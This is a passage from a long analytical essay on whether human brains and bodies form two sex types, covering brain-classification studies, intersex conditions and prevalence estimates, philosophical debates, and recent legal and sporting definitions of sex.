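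Joel and colleagues' own figures show some consistency among brain regions. If the ten regions in the first collection had varied independently among men, about 74% of the men would have had variable brains and about 0.2% consistent ones. The actual figures were 35% and 8.6%. This doesn't show that sex caused the consistency, though, because the participants were aged 18 to 79, and ageing could easily have affected many regions at once.

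Joel's idea of a type is demanding, as the ten activities in the table show. They included boxing, scrapbooking and watching talk shows, and researchers chose them because they were strongly associated with one sex among students at an American university. About 99% of the men but only 14% of the women had more male-end than female-end activities. Joel and her colleagues still deny that the men and women are two types of people, because knowing someone's sex doesn't reveal which particular activities they like. A cluster theorist such as Boyd would not require sex to predict particular activities in order to count men and women as two types.

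Chekroud, Ward and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns in the human brain mosaic discriminate males from females*, accepted that brains fail Joel's two conditions but argued that many features together can still distinguish the sexes. According to Mind Hacks' *No male and female brain types* (2017), the critics reported classifying brains by sex with 69–77% accuracy on Joel's data and 93% on another collection.

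Joel had never denied this. In her response she wrote that researchers can clearly predict a person's sex from the brain, but that she was asking whether they can predict the brain from the person's sex. The evidence supports her on that question. Even in the ten regions with the largest sex differences in the first collection, sex explains only 11–15% of the variation in volume, and the rest is variation among women and among men.

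### Looking for types without labels

Joel, Persico and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Human Brain Structure*, looked for types in 2,176 brains using methods other than the consistency test. The first was anomaly detection. They trained a program on a set of women's brains. It then measured how far each new brain was from its nearest neighbours in that set and classed the brain as abnormal if the distance was too great. If women had their own type of brain, the program should have classed most men's brains as abnormal.

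A program trained on women's brains hardly ever rejected men's brains more often than other women's. In the first of two collections, women's brains were only 1.09 times as likely as men's to pass as normal. When the researchers trained the program on men's brains instead, women's brains were slightly more likely to pass than other men's. When they trained it on the faces of one monkey species, it rejected every face from another.

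Joel and colleagues then used unsupervised clustering to divide the brains into between two and ten groups. In the first collection, the two-group division that best separated the sexes put 66% of the women and 56% of the men in the same group. A woman and a man had a 52% chance of being in the same group, compared with 55% for two women and 51% for two men. When they divided the brains into more groups, the only groups with a large majority of one sex were small. They concluded that the common types of brain are common in both sexes, and that the sexes differ mainly in how often they have certain rare types.

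Finally, the researchers trained a program on brains from Boston labelled by sex. It identified the sex of other Boston brains about 77% of the time. They also tested it on brains from Beijing, Tel Aviv and Cambridge, and trained separate programs on brains from each of those cities to see whether they classified brains the same way as the Boston one.

In one version of the analysis, the Beijing and Boston programs correctly classified 73% and 75% of the Beijing brains, but gave the same answer for only 71%. If both had learned the same distinction, their answers should have matched for up to 98%. Joel and colleagues inferred that a brain typical of women in one place may be typical of men in another.

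This is the weakest part of the study. The local programs were trained on fewer brains, and in the same version of the analysis, the Tel Aviv program classified only 53% of Tel Aviv brains correctly, while the Boston program classified 71% of them correctly. If a program does little better than guessing, its disagreement with another program is almost no evidence of whether the sexes differ in the same way in both cities. Small samples could produce this result even if the differences were the same everywhere.

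The clustering is better evidence, but Del Giudice pointed out that clustering programs also put women and men in the same groups when they sort pictures of faces, although people can tell the sexes apart by face more than 95% of the time. Failing to find two groups therefore doesn't prove that there is no clear difference.

The geometry of many dimensions helps to explain why. Suppose we measure 100 uncorrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each sex. The typical distance between two women is then √(2 × 100), or about 14.1. If the sexes are separated by a distance D, the typical distance between a woman and a man is:

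√(2 × 100 + D²)

For a D of 3.2, roughly the figure for faces, the distance between a man and a woman is 14.5. That is only about 2.5% more than the distance between two women, so a program without information about which direction separates the sexes will barely detect the difference.

Joel and colleagues reduced this problem by compressing their measurements before clustering, typically to about 13 dimensions. But compression usually keeps the directions in which people vary most, and those may have little to do with sex. Their methods can find very sharp divisions, since they separated the two monkey species perfectly. It is much less clear whether they would find a division as sharp as the one between women's and men's faces.

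### Sex or head size?

When Joel and colleagues clustered brains by the volumes of 168 regions without correcting for total brain size, a woman and a man had a 35% chance of sharing a group, compared with 71% for two women and 61% for two men. After correction, the chances were almost equal again.

Men's brains are about 9–12% larger than women's on average, according to the review *Pain mechanisms in the transgender individual*. The programs seem to have sorted the uncorrected brains by size. They put two small brains in the same group 89% of the time, two large brains 75% of the time, and a small and a large brain only 19% of the time. In this collection, 83% of the women had a skull volume below the median and 83% of the men had one above it, so guessing sex from skull volume alone would have been correct 83% of the time.

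Correcting for brain size is not always right. If sex makes some brains larger, and larger brains need different proportions of tissue, the correction removes some of the effects of sex. For someone asking whether sex affects the brain at all, the uncorrected difference matters. But a difference in size is not enough to make two types of brain, just as tall and short people don't have two types of skeleton.

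Head size is also hard to correct for completely, because it affects the ratio of white to grey matter and the connections within and between the two halves of the brain. A program may therefore detect head size from measurements that seem unrelated to it.

### A network trained on brain activity

Ryali, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning models reveal replicable, generalizable, and behaviorally relevant sex differences*, used brain activity instead of anatomy. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which changes with activity in each brain region. Many earlier programs learned from a table of how closely the signals from each pair of regions rose and fell together. Ryali and colleagues' network learned from the changing signals themselves, recorded while people lay in the scanner with no task to perform.

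The main data came from the Human Connectome Project, a large American collection of brain scans. In *Researchers are able to classify male and female brains with >90% accuracy*, the newsletter Beautiful Minds reports that the network was more than 90% accurate, that the result held in repeated scans of the same people, and that the team tested it in three separate groups of young adults. Ryali and colleagues concluded that brains don't lie on a continuum from female to male.

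They also looked for the regions that most helped the network. Stanford Medicine (2024) lists the default mode network, which is involved in thinking about oneself, and the striatum and limbic network, which are involved in learning and reward. It adds that the work doesn't settle what causes the differences. This caveat is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, quoted in GEN's *AI finds women and men differ with respect to brain organization*, that the findings underscore the role of sex as a "biological determinant". A network trained on adults can't separate the effects of their bodies from those of how they have lived.

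The network was less accurate on people from other collections. It misclassified 18% of them, as Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues, including the neuroscientists Gina Rippon and Lise Eliot, pointed out in a 2025 letter, *Not so binary or generalizable*. This is about the average error rate for similar studies over the previous 12 years.

The difference between 90% and 82% accuracy matters for the claim about a continuum. If the network's scores follow bell curves, 90% accuracy corresponds to a D of about 2.6, which is enough for a plot of everyone's scores to have two peaks. At 82%, D would be about 1.8, and the plot would have only one peak.

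Ryali and colleagues published a plot in which women and men form two completely separate clouds of points. They selected the measures derived from the network that differed most between the sexes, then used a technique that displays many measures in two dimensions. Lockhart and colleagues object that perfect separation is easy to achieve with millions of adjustable numbers and only about 1,500 observations. If we took as many random measurements of each person as there were people, a simple weighted sum could perfectly separate any two groups, including people born on odd- and even-numbered days. A plot like this is informative only if the separation holds for people whose data weren't used to train the network.

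Lockhart and colleagues also criticise the paper for mentioning total brain volume in its introduction but leaving it out of the analysis. They cite earlier work on the same collection in which brain size affected how well programs could identify sex, even from brain activity.

Ryali and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, but they have a reasonable defence. An accuracy of 82% on people in other datasets is far above chance, and scanners in different places introduce errors that make the sexes look more alike. GEN also reports that the team could predict cognitive performance from brain features using separate models for women and men. That would be better evidence than accuracy alone, because it predicts something other than sex, though other researchers would need to replicate the result.

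### Other attempts

Several other teams have predicted sex from brain activity. Weis, Patil and colleagues (2019), in *Sex Classification by Resting State Brain Connectivity*, trained a program on data from 434 people and tested it on two other groups, including 941 people from a separate German study. It still identified sex reliably, which suggests that such programs learn more than the quirks of one dataset.

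In *Brain functional connectivity, but not neuroanatomy*, a 2025 study of 3,129 young people, a program identified the sex of new participants with 85% accuracy. The researchers adjusted for puberty and for head movement in the scanner, because boys and girls differed in both. But they trained and tested the program only on participants whose sex and gender measures were aligned, so it might be less accurate for young people in general.

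Head movement is a particular risk because it distorts the signals these programs learn from. To deal with such problems, Leming and Suckling (2021), in *Deep learning for sex classification in resting-state and task functional brain networks*, used an algorithm to balance several possible confounding factors before training their network. The network could still classify sex, and did so better from scans at rest than from scans made during a task.

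The highest accuracy in telling sex from the brain comes from scans of how water moves through brain tissue. Science-Based Medicine describes a study of 471 men and 560 women aged 22 to 37, in which three kinds of neural network identified sex with 92–98% accuracy. The networks may be less accurate for other people, because the participants were all young and healthy, and the retina programs discussed earlier became less accurate when researchers tested them on photographs from elsewhere.

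*Testing the masculinization hypothesis in a sample of 23,935 human brains* examines a traditional theory that testosterone turns a brain that would have been female into a male one. If the theory is right, women's measurements should come from one distribution and men's from another. The results suggest that both sexes' measurements come from the same two distributions, one more common in women and the other in men. A single person may have some measurements from each. This supports the mosaic view without relying on Joel's end zones.

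### Predicting a label and finding a type

The two sides agree about most of the evidence. Joel accepts that programs can predict sex from brains, and Chekroud and colleagues accept that few brains are consistent by her standard. In *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning*, the philosopher Ward (2026) argues that the remaining dispute comes mainly from assumptions about what it would take for there to be two types of brain, and that both sides assume something implausible.

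Joel's requirement is close to essentialism, since every feature of a brain must match the brain's type. Few biological categories would meet that standard. Treating a successful classifier as proof of a type is the opposite mistake. Ward says that we should not confuse supervised classification with scientific classification.

A network can learn to sort brains into two groups even if brains don't come in two types. For example, it could accurately distinguish the brains of people over 45 from those of younger people, because brains change throughout adult life. But nothing special happens on a person's 45th birthday, and the same network could have learned a boundary at 44 or 50. In *Because the machine can discriminate*, Lockhart argues that machine learning offered a "truly categorical" method to researchers who already thought of the sexes as categorically different. A program with only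 two labels to choose from will put every brain into one of two groups, whatever the brains are like.

Ward uses cluster theories of natural kinds instead, and concludes that female and male brains are not natural kinds. The cluster is weak because sex does little to tie brain features together. If sex were the only link between two features with the same d, their correlation across the whole population would equal the share of variation that sex explains in each. For a d of 0.8, typical of the ten regions in Joel's first collection, this is 0.14. In the invented example of groups A and B, where the two clusters are obvious, belonging to a group gives any two traits a correlation of 0.64. If we know that one brain region has a male-typical volume, we can therefore infer very little, through sex, about another region.

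Del Giudice, like Ward, rejects Joel's strict standard, so his objection is a useful test of Ward's conclusion. He argues that faces also mix female-typical and male-typical features, yet we can still place them on a meaningful scale from female to male. Such a scale can exist even if it explains only a small part of the variation between people. He is right that a mosaic doesn't rule out such a scale, and that clustering programs can miss it.

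But Del Giudice is defending a continuum, which Ryali and colleagues claim to have refuted, and a continuum is not enough to establish two types of brain. His comparison with faces also weakens the case for two types, since 82% accuracy on new people corresponds to a D of about 1.8, compared with about 3.2 for faces. He agrees that training computer programs to identify sex has limited value, because "prediction does not equate understanding". His objection therefore does not refute Ward's conclusion, though the weak links between brain features support it better than the failure of unsupervised clustering does.

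Better measurements could change this. Ward thinks some unsupervised methods might help identify natural kinds if researchers use them cautiously. To find two types of brain, a program working without labels would have to sort brains into two groups that largely match the sexes, reappear in other countries and remain after correction for head size. The groups should also predict something the researchers didn't measure, such as the course of a disease.

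The theorem about translating between concepts can also be used to judge the present evidence. Suppose that brain anatomy and brain activity each let a program identify sex correctly 84% of the time. Each then leaves up to 0.634 bits of uncertainty about a person's sex. Bob, the agent from the earlier example, fully explains how anatomy and activity are connected, but he may do it with concepts such as age and brain size. The theorem guarantees only that his concepts leave no more than twice that uncertainty about sex, or 1.27 bits. He would have just one bit of uncertainty if he knew nothing, so the theorem doesn't show that his concepts contain any information about sex.

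| Result | Correct guesses | Most uncertainty about sex that remains | Theorem's limit if two sets of measurements did this well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston grey matter (Joel and colleagues) | 77% | 0.78 bits | 1.56 bits |
| Brain activity, other collections (Ryali and colleagues) | 82% | 0.68 bits | 1.36 bits |
| Example in the text | 84% | 0.63 bits | 1.27 bits |
| Brain activity, main collection (Ryali and colleagues) | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
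| Movement of water, best network (Science-Based Medicine) | 98% | 0.14 bits | 0.28 bits |

An accuracy figure alone can't support a guarantee unless it is above about 89%. If two unrelated sets of brain measurements could each reach 98% in people from many countries, his concepts would have to contain most of the information about sex. Even then, they would not have to divide brains into two types, because a concept can contain information about sex and still vary smoothly from one person to the next.

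## What happens when the markers of sex disagree?

The markers of sex are chromosomes, gonads, gametes, hormones, genitals and secondary characteristics such as breasts or a beard. They agree in almost everyone because the earlier ones help produce the later ones. Occasionally a step in this process goes differently, and a person has some markers typical of one sex and some typical of the other.

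### From chromosomes to anatomy

An egg normally carries an X chromosome, and a sperm carries either an X or a Y. For about the first six weeks, XX and XY embryos have the same sexual anatomy. Both have gonads that can become ovaries or testes. Both also have two pairs of ducts, one that can form a uterus and fallopian tubes and one that can form the passages for sperm. After that, development usually goes like this:

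1. In an XY embryo, a gene called SRY, usually found on the Y chromosome, switches on in the gonads and starts a chain of gene activity that turns them into testes. Without SRY, the gonads normally become ovaries.
2. The testes release a hormone that makes the uterine ducts wither, along with testosterone, which preserves the sperm ducts. In a fetus without testes, the uterine ducts develop and the sperm ducts wither.
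3. An enzyme called 5-alpha-reductase turns some of the testosterone into a more potent hormone, dihydrotestosterone (DHT). DHT makes the outer tissue grow into a penis and scrotum. Without it, the same tissue becomes a clitoris and labia.
4. At puberty, testosterone from the testes deepens the voice and builds muscle, while oestrogen from the ovaries makes the breasts grow.

Textbooks have often described the female path as a default that a fetus follows when nothing intervenes. *Are There Two Sexes?* warns that this description has significant flaws. Ovaries depend on particular genes being active.

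Development can diverge at any of these steps. SRY sometimes moves to an X chromosome while sperm are forming, and an XX child who inherits that chromosome usually develops testes and a male body. If SRY is faulty, an XY child can develop a uterus and female genitals. Some people have an unusual number of sex chromosomes. For example, people with a single X (Turner syndrome) have female genitals, and people with two Xs and a Y (Klinefelter syndrome) have male genitals, though most people with either condition are infertile.

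### Three conditions

In complete androgen insensitivity, an XY fetus develops testes that release hormones as usual. But the fetus's cells can't respond to androgens, the family of hormones that includes testosterone, so the child is born with female genitals. The hormone that removes the uterine ducts still works, so she has no uterus. At puberty her body converts some of the testosterone to oestrogen, and her breasts grow. In *A response to Anne Fausto-Sterling*, the physician Leonard Sax notes that doctors seldom suspect the condition until a girl comes to them because she has never menstruated.

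In congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH), a faulty enzyme blocks the production of some adrenal hormones, and the adrenal glands make too much androgen instead. In an XX fetus, the extra androgen makes the genitals look partly or, less often, completely male, but she still has ovaries and a uterus.

In 5-alpha-reductase deficiency, an XY fetus has testes and normal testosterone but makes too little DHT, so the genitals look female or ambiguous at birth. At puberty, the surge of testosterone deepens the voice, builds muscle and makes the penis grow. The Simbari of New Guinea and villagers in the Dominican Republic had noticed and named this condition.

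| Marker | Complete androgen insensitivity | CAH in an XX child | 5-alpha-reductase deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromosomes | XY | XX | XY |
| Gonads | Testes, inside the body | Ovaries | Testes |
| Gametes | No eggs, and normally no mature sperm | Eggs | Sperm in some cases |
| Hormones | High testosterone, with no effect | High androgens | Normal male testosterone, low DHT |
| Uterus | No | Yes | No |
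| Genitals at birth | Female | Ambiguous, sometimes male | Female or ambiguous |
| Puberty | Breasts, little body hair | Female, if treated | Mostly male |

If we know what caused a mixture in this table, we can predict which markers will disagree, and this kind of prediction was one of the tests of a discovered category. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient's androgen receptors don't work can predict testes, breasts and the lack of a uterus before examining her. The three conditions refute any rule that all the markers must agree, but they support Khalidi's view of the sexes as traits linked by causes.

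These cases are also a reason not to treat any one marker as a stand-in for the rest. In complete androgen insensitivity, the chromosomes correctly predict the gonads and the missing uterus but incorrectly predict nearly every visible sex trait.

### Why estimates run from 0.018% to 1.7%

Melanie Blackless, Anne Fausto-Sterling and colleagues surveyed the medical literature in *How sexually dimorphic are we?* (2000). They counted everyone whose chromosomes, gonads, hormones or genitals depart from an ideal female or male, and concluded that such people might account for as many as 2% of births. Their figure of 1.7% became famous.

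Sax replied in 2002 that "intersex" should cover only people whose bodies can't be classified as female or male, or whose bodies don't match their chromosomes. He used the same rates but left out five of the ten conditions on the list.

| Condition | Births per 100,000 | Does Sax count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Late-onset CAH | 1,500 | No |
| Klinefelter syndrome (XXY) | 92 | No |
| Other unusual sets of sex chromosomes, such as XXX and XYY | 64 | No |
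| Turner syndrome (single X) | 37 | No |
| Vagina partly undeveloped | 17 | No |
| Classic CAH | 7.8 | Yes |
| Complete androgen insensitivity | 7.6 | Yes |
| Both ovarian and testicular tissue | 1.2 | Yes |
| Cause unknown | 0.9 | Yes |
| Partial androgen insensitivity | 0.8 | Yes |

The whole list adds up to about 1,728 births per 100,000, and Sax's five conditions add up to about 18. Most of the gap comes from late-onset CAH, a mild form that usually appears in adolescence or later. Babies with it are born with genitals that match their chromosomes. The most common first sign in men is thinning hair, and many people never learn that they have it. Without this condition, the longer list would total about 230 per 100,000.

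The rate for late-onset CAH is also doubtful. InterAction, an Australian intersex organisation, reports that CAH affects 37 in 1,000 Ashkenazi Jews but only 0.005 in 1,000 New Zealanders. The first figure is mainly for the mild form, so a worldwide average depends heavily on which populations researchers sample. Carrie Hull of the University of Toronto criticised the 1.7% figure in a letter to the journal, and Fausto-Sterling appeared to accept the criticism, according to *Responding to a ‘Fabulous Takedown’ of My Work*, a post in Reality's Last Stand, a newsletter hostile to her views. Why Evolution Is True's *Once again, Scientific American distorts biology, and now history* (2022) puts Sax's figure at one-twentieth of a revised estimate, which would make that estimate about 0.36%.

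Sax's count also has problems, even by his own definition. About half of the babies with classic CAH are XY boys, whose markers agree, so he should have left them out. He should have added XX men who carry SRY and people with 5-alpha-reductase deficiency, for which ISNA, a former American intersex organisation, gave no estimate. The first correction would lower his count slightly, and the second would raise it slightly.

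Deciding where ambiguity begins is a bigger difficulty. Sax cites a study of 220 women with late-onset CAH in which 10% had a mildly enlarged clitoris, which he doesn't regard as ambiguous. If the rate of 1,500 per 100,000 births were right and those women were typical, about 75 girls in every 100,000 births would eventually have this feature. Counting them would multiply his total by five.

Doctors who need to plan services use other measures. BMJ Best Practice, a reference guide for clinicians, puts atypical genitals at up to 1 in 300 births. Specialists become involved in about 1 in 3,000 births, and doctors delay recording the baby's sex in 1 in 11,000. Intersex Human Rights Australia points out in *Intersex population figures* that any count made at birth misses traits that appear at puberty or later.

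So the famous figures measure different things. It is a mistake to read 1.7% as the share of people whose sex is hard to classify. Sax quotes a reviewer in *American Scientist* who made it, writing that 17 in every 1,000 people have either the chromosomes of one sex and the anatomy of the other, or anatomy that is half male and half female. By the survey's own rates, the number is closer to 2 in 10,000.

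The low figure is also better for judging how well one marker predicts another. For example, someone who predicts male genitals from the Y chromosome of a man with Klinefelter syndrome will be right. The high figure is more useful for estimating how many people have a difference in sexual development that might one day need medical attention.

### Are there two sexes in humans?

If sexes are ways of reproducing, then humans have two. The biologists Wolfgang Goymann, Henrik Brumm and Peter Kappeler defended this view in 2023, arguing that biological sex is binary even though animals have a great variety of sex roles. No human is known to make a third kind of gamete, not even people with both ovarian and testicular tissue.

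Watkins and DiMarco (2025), in *Sex eliminativism*, object that biologists have made it impossible to refute the claim that sexes come in twos. Biologists apply the word "sex" only to species with two types of gamete and use "mating type" for the others, so no species could have three sexes, whatever anyone discovered. Watkins and DiMarco are right about the general claim. But we know from observation, not from the definition of sex, that humans, unlike some algae, make two kinds of gamete with nothing in between.

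Classifying individual people by their gametes is harder, because children don't yet make sperm and many adults make no gametes at all. Griffiths accepts that many individuals are not clearly of either sex, but thinks this doesn't increase the number of sexes. The philosophers Rifkin and Garson proposed in 2023 that an animal is male if it has any trait whose function is to help make small gametes, whether or not the trait works. Under this definition, a woman with complete androgen insensitivity would be male because she has testes.

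*Are There Two Sexes?*, a 2025 paper on the PhilSci Archive, uses cases like hers to argue that gametes can't settle the matter for humans. If her body counts as male, the range of male bodies includes one that looks typically female, and the female and male ranges largely coincide. Nobody classifies a newborn or an ancient skeleton by looking at its gametes. The paper accepts two reproductive roles but calls the idea of two and only two human sexes "simply false", because no two body types both match the gametes perfectly and include everybody.

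The point about ranges is weaker than it looks, because two ranges can overlap even when almost nobody falls in the overlap. Some women are taller than most men, but a height of 190 centimetres is still good evidence that someone is a man. Complete androgen insensitivity occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 births, so it hardly changes what we should expect of a person's body.

The conclusion also depends on a standard close to essentialism, that the two body types must cover everyone without exception. Cluster theories such as Boyd's don't require that, and the paper describes the sexes within a species as cluster concepts. So the disagreement with cluster theorists is mostly about whether "there are two sexes" means that there are two clusters, which is true, or that everyone belongs to one of them, though some people don't clearly belong to either.

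Sax goes too far in the other direction when he concludes that human sexuality is "a dichotomy, not a continuum" because more than 99.98% of people are either male or female. The rarity of intermediate cases shows a gap between two large groups, as in Whewell's comparison with scattered trees between two forests. It doesn't establish which group each intermediate person belongs to, or that the person must belong to one.

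Intermediate cases also don't form a third group. Fausto-Sterling suggested in 1993 that humans have five sexes, adding three intersex categories to female and male. A few years later she preferred to describe sex and gender as points in a space with many dimensions. This description fits the evidence better, because the three conditions described above have different causes and produce different bodies. Someone who learns only that a person is intersex can't infer whether that person has a uterus.

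The count matters for how doctors treat children. ISNA reported that one or two babies in every 1,000 have surgery to make their genitals look more typical. *Are There Two Sexes?* finds the usual justification inconsistent. If doctors have established that a baby is male, his genitals are by definition a form of male genitals, and the doctors could explain this to his parents instead of operating. This is a strong argument against surgery meant only to make a child look more male or female, but it doesn't apply to surgery for a medical problem, such as difficulty urinating.

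### Different definitions for different questions

In *Sex Contextualism*, Richardson (2022) argues that what "sex" means in a laboratory study, how many categories it has and whether it matters at all depend on what the researchers are investigating. She compares sex with age. Everyone has one date of birth, but a 72-year-old may have a heart that resembles a typical 40-year-old's, so researchers choose the measure of age that suits their question.

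Cells grown in a dish are her clearest example. The HeLa line, which appears in tens of thousands of studies, came from a woman's tumour in 1951, yet researchers have used it to study prostate cancer. In one analysis of cell lines from men, at least 40% had lost the Y chromosome. Researchers seem to learn little by calling such cells female or male. The question matters in practice because the US National Institutes of Health has since 2016 expected the researchers it funds to account for sex even in studies of cells.

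Contextualism is persuasive about cells, which don't reproduce sexually or develop into bodies. Watkins and DiMarco ask what makes the various definitions all definitions of sex. Richardson deliberately says little in answer, because she thinks there is no "sex itself" behind them. There is a better answer for whole human beings, whose chromosomes, gonads, hormones and genitals are stages of one developmental process, so a researcher who measures one of them can usually infer the others. In *Sex as a Biological Kind*, Rosario (2023) defines sex by this process instead of by the evolution of gametes.

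### Should researchers stop using "sex"?

Watkins and DiMarco think researchers should consider abandoning the concept of sex in much of biology and medicine. They would replace it with whatever a study is really about, such as hormone levels, chromosomes or types of gamete. They adapt an argument the philosopher Carlos Santana made about biodiversity. They argue that if a concept has several measures, those measures should correlate highly, because otherwise results from one can't be compared with results from another. They claim that the measures of sex don't correlate highly, and infer that sex, as biologists now understand it, isn't biologically real.

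The claim about correlation is the weak point. It holds across species, where chromosomes and genitals follow different rules, and for some measures within a species, such as a person's hormone level on a given day. But few measures in biology correlate as well as human chromosomes, gonads and genitals, which agree in well over 99.9% of people even if Sax's count is several times too low.

Watkins and DiMarco also argue that people use the supposed reality of biological sex to deny transgender people services and documents, and that such harms count against accepting it. Harm is a good reason to be careful about how and where people use a concept, but it isn't evidence about whether the traits cluster.

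Their practical advice doesn't depend on either argument and can be tested on Richardson's best example. In 2015 researchers in Alabama found that female mice survived infected wounds without treatment. When they repeated the experiment, all the untreated females died. The first group happened to be at the stage of their reproductive cycle when oestrogen is highest, and the second at a stage when it is low. Sex could not explain the difference, because every mouse was female. The researchers proposed giving oestrogen to wounded soldiers of both sexes.

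If sex affects survival only through oestrogen, knowing an animal's sex doesn't help researchers predict its survival once they have measured its oestrogen. Sex is then only a stand-in for oestrogen, and a poor one if oestrogen levels vary a lot within each sex.

Body mass can work in the same way. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 1 milligram per kilogram, and men average 85 kilograms and women 70, with a standard deviation of 14 within each sex. A doctor who prescribes the average dose for each sex will give a 100-kilogram woman 70 milligrams, which is 30% too little, and a 60-kilogram man 85 milligrams, which is over 40% too much. Sex explains only 22% of the variation in body mass here, so weighing patients is far more useful for setting the dose than knowing their sex.

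But sex still helps predict the outcome if it also acts through something nobody has measured. Suppose the drug's effect also depends on a liver enzyme that is more active in men. A woman and a man who both weigh 75 kilograms will then respond differently on average, so knowing their sex will improve the prediction even when the doctor knows their weight. Researchers can ignore sex without losing accuracy only when they have measured every factor through which it affects the outcome. They seldom know all of these factors, and hospitals record few patients' hormone levels, though they record nearly every patient's sex.

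Comparing the sexes can also lead researchers to the specific variable. Lupus, for example, is much more common in women, which could be because of hormones, chromosomes or differences in how women and men live. In 2008 Hal Scofield and colleagues estimated that men with Klinefelter syndrome are about 14 times as likely as other men to develop lupus, which makes their risk close to that of women. These men have male anatomy but two X chromosomes, so the result suggests that the second X raises the risk. A study that recorded only sex would have missed this, but researchers would have had little reason to look for it if lupus were equally common in both sexes.

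This supports measuring more much better than it supports deleting the record of sex. *Sex contextualism in laboratory research* (Pape, Miyagi and colleagues, 2024) more moderately asks researchers to specify which sex-related variables they mean and to analyse them rigorously. Watkins and DiMarco also allow for moderate versions of their proposal, including one that keeps sex as a social category. Evolutionary biology would lose little from their changes, since "Why are there usually two types of gamete?" is a clearer question than "Why are there two sexes?"

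### Where institutions have to choose

A biologist can leave an unusual case unclassified, but a registrar, judge or race organiser often has to classify it. When the markers disagree, the classification depends on which marker the rule uses.

Two earlier American rules relied on markers that officials could easily check. In 2016 North Carolina required people in government buildings to use the toilets that matched the sex on their birth certificates, though it replaced the law a year later. In 2018 the US health department drafted a definition of sex based on the genitals at birth, with genetic tests to settle disputes. Officials called this basis "clear, grounded in science, objective, and administrable". Richardson objects that it would have excluded transgender and intersex people from civil rights protections. The definition could also have classified a woman with complete androgen insensitivity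 as female by her genitals, then as male by a genetic test if somebody disputed her sex.

President Trump's executive order of 20 January 2025 defines sex by gametes instead. It defines a female as a person "belonging, at conception, to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell", and defines a male the same way, but with the small reproductive cell. The order was meant to stop federal agencies from using gender identity in place of sex, and fixing a person's sex at conception rules out any later change.

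Early embryos have neither ovaries nor testes, so the critics who joked that the order had made everyone female were wrong to assume that all embryos start out female. The more serious criticism is that a newly fertilised egg makes no gametes, so something else must determine its sex, and the order doesn't specify what. Chromosomes are the obvious candidate, but an XX embryo that carries SRY will probably grow into a man with testes. In February 2025 the health department issued a fuller definition, which refers to a reproductive system with the function of producing eggs or sperm, even if it never produces any. That comes close to Rifkin and Garson's proposal, and in practice it makes the gonads decisive. In November 2025 the US Supreme Court let the government apply its policy to passports while a legal challenge continued.

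Under British law, a person can obtain a certificate that changes their legal sex. In a case brought by the campaign group For Women Scotland, the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously in April 2025 that the certificate does not change a person's sex under the Equality Act 2010, because "sex" in the Act means biological sex. One of the judges' reasons was that the Act would otherwise be inconsistent. It protects women who are pregnant, so if the certificate determined a person's sex, the Act would not protect a pregnant person whose legal sex was male.

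In *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court used "biological sex" to mean a person's sex at birth and treated the characteristics involved as self-explanatory. It did not have to choose among the markers of sex, because nobody in the case disputed what they showed. The ruling therefore leaves it unclear how the Equality Act 2010 treats a woman with complete androgen insensitivity, who has XY chromosomes and testes but was recorded as a girl at birth because her external anatomy is female.

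Since September 2025, World Athletics, which governs track and field, has required athletes who enter the women's category at world-ranking competitions to take a one-time test for the SRY gene, using a cheek swab or blood sample. Its earlier rule for athletes with differences of sex development set a limit on testosterone, which varies and needs repeated checks. SRY doesn't change, and it is a good sign of testes and therefore of a male puberty, which gives men their advantage in strength and speed.

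The test is only a screen, though. World Athletics lets women with complete androgen insensitivity compete even though they have SRY, because testosterone has no effect on them. So the rule is about whether an athlete's body has responded to male levels of androgen, and testing for the gene is a simple way to find out in most cases.

| Rule | Marker | Complete androgen insensitivity | CAH in an XX person | 5-alpha-reductase deficiency |
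|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health department draft, 2018 | Genitals at birth, then genes | Female unless disputed | Depends on the genitals, but female by genetic test | Often female unless disputed |
| US order, 2025, as the health department explained it | Gametes, in practice gonads | Probably male | Female | Male |
| UK Supreme Court, 2025 | Sex at birth | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| World Athletics, 2025 | SRY, with an exception | May compete as a woman | May compete as a woman | Excluded, apart from transitional cases |

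Andrew Sinclair, who led the discovery of SRY in 1990, opposes this use of the test. He points out that it detects only whether the gene is present. It doesn't show whether the gene works, whether testes formed, or whether the body makes testosterone and can respond to it.

At the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, 8 of 3,387 female athletes tested positive for SRY. Seven had complete or partial androgen insensitivity, and doctors believed that the eighth had 5-alpha-reductase deficiency and had already had her testes removed. Officials allowed all eight to compete. The athletes with complete insensitivity would also be eligible under the 2025 rule, but only after further medical examination. Some of the others might not be.

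## Can a choice of category boundary be mistaken?

Two people can agree on every fact about someone's body and life and still disagree about whether that person is a woman. They may only be using the word differently, with neither of them wrong, though some ways of using a word seem to describe the world worse than others. The best-known dispute about this began with how to classify whales.

### King Solomon's fish

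In *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a time traveller who tells King Solomon that a whale is not a fish. Solomon's Hebrew word *dag* covers finned animals that swim in the sea, and *behemah* covers four-legged animals that live on land. The traveller explains that whales have tiny hairs and that their genes are closer to a cow's than to a herring's. Solomon can believe this and still call the whale a *dag*, because he only wants to know which ministry should manage whale oil, and the Ministry of Dag has ships while the Ministry of Behemah has hunters on horseback.

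Alexander holds that once we know all the facts about whales, such as that they have hair, there is no further fact about whether they are fish. In his view, calling them fish isn't false, although it would be false to say that they are as closely related to herring as salmon are.

He compares category boundaries to national borders. Someone dividing land between Israelis and Palestinians could do it foolishly, for example by making the Palestinian state a perfect circle around an Israeli city. That border would achieve none of the usual aims of drawing borders, but it wouldn't be factually incorrect. Sensible borders can also look odd. In 2014 Turkey owned a tiny plot inside Syria because it contained the tomb of an ancestor of the Ottoman Turks.

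Alexander then applies this to gender. Typical men have a Y chromosome, male genitals and a male identity, but some people have only some of these traits, so we need a tie-breaker. Many people assume it is the Y chromosome, but Alexander doubts they would stick to this rule, because he expects most of them to class women with complete androgen insensitivity, who have a Y chromosome, as women. The transgender movement proposes self-identification instead. Alexander had just admitted a suicidal transgender man to the hospital where he worked. He argues that people who can accept an odd border to honour a tomb should accept an odd boundary around "man" or "woman" to save a life.

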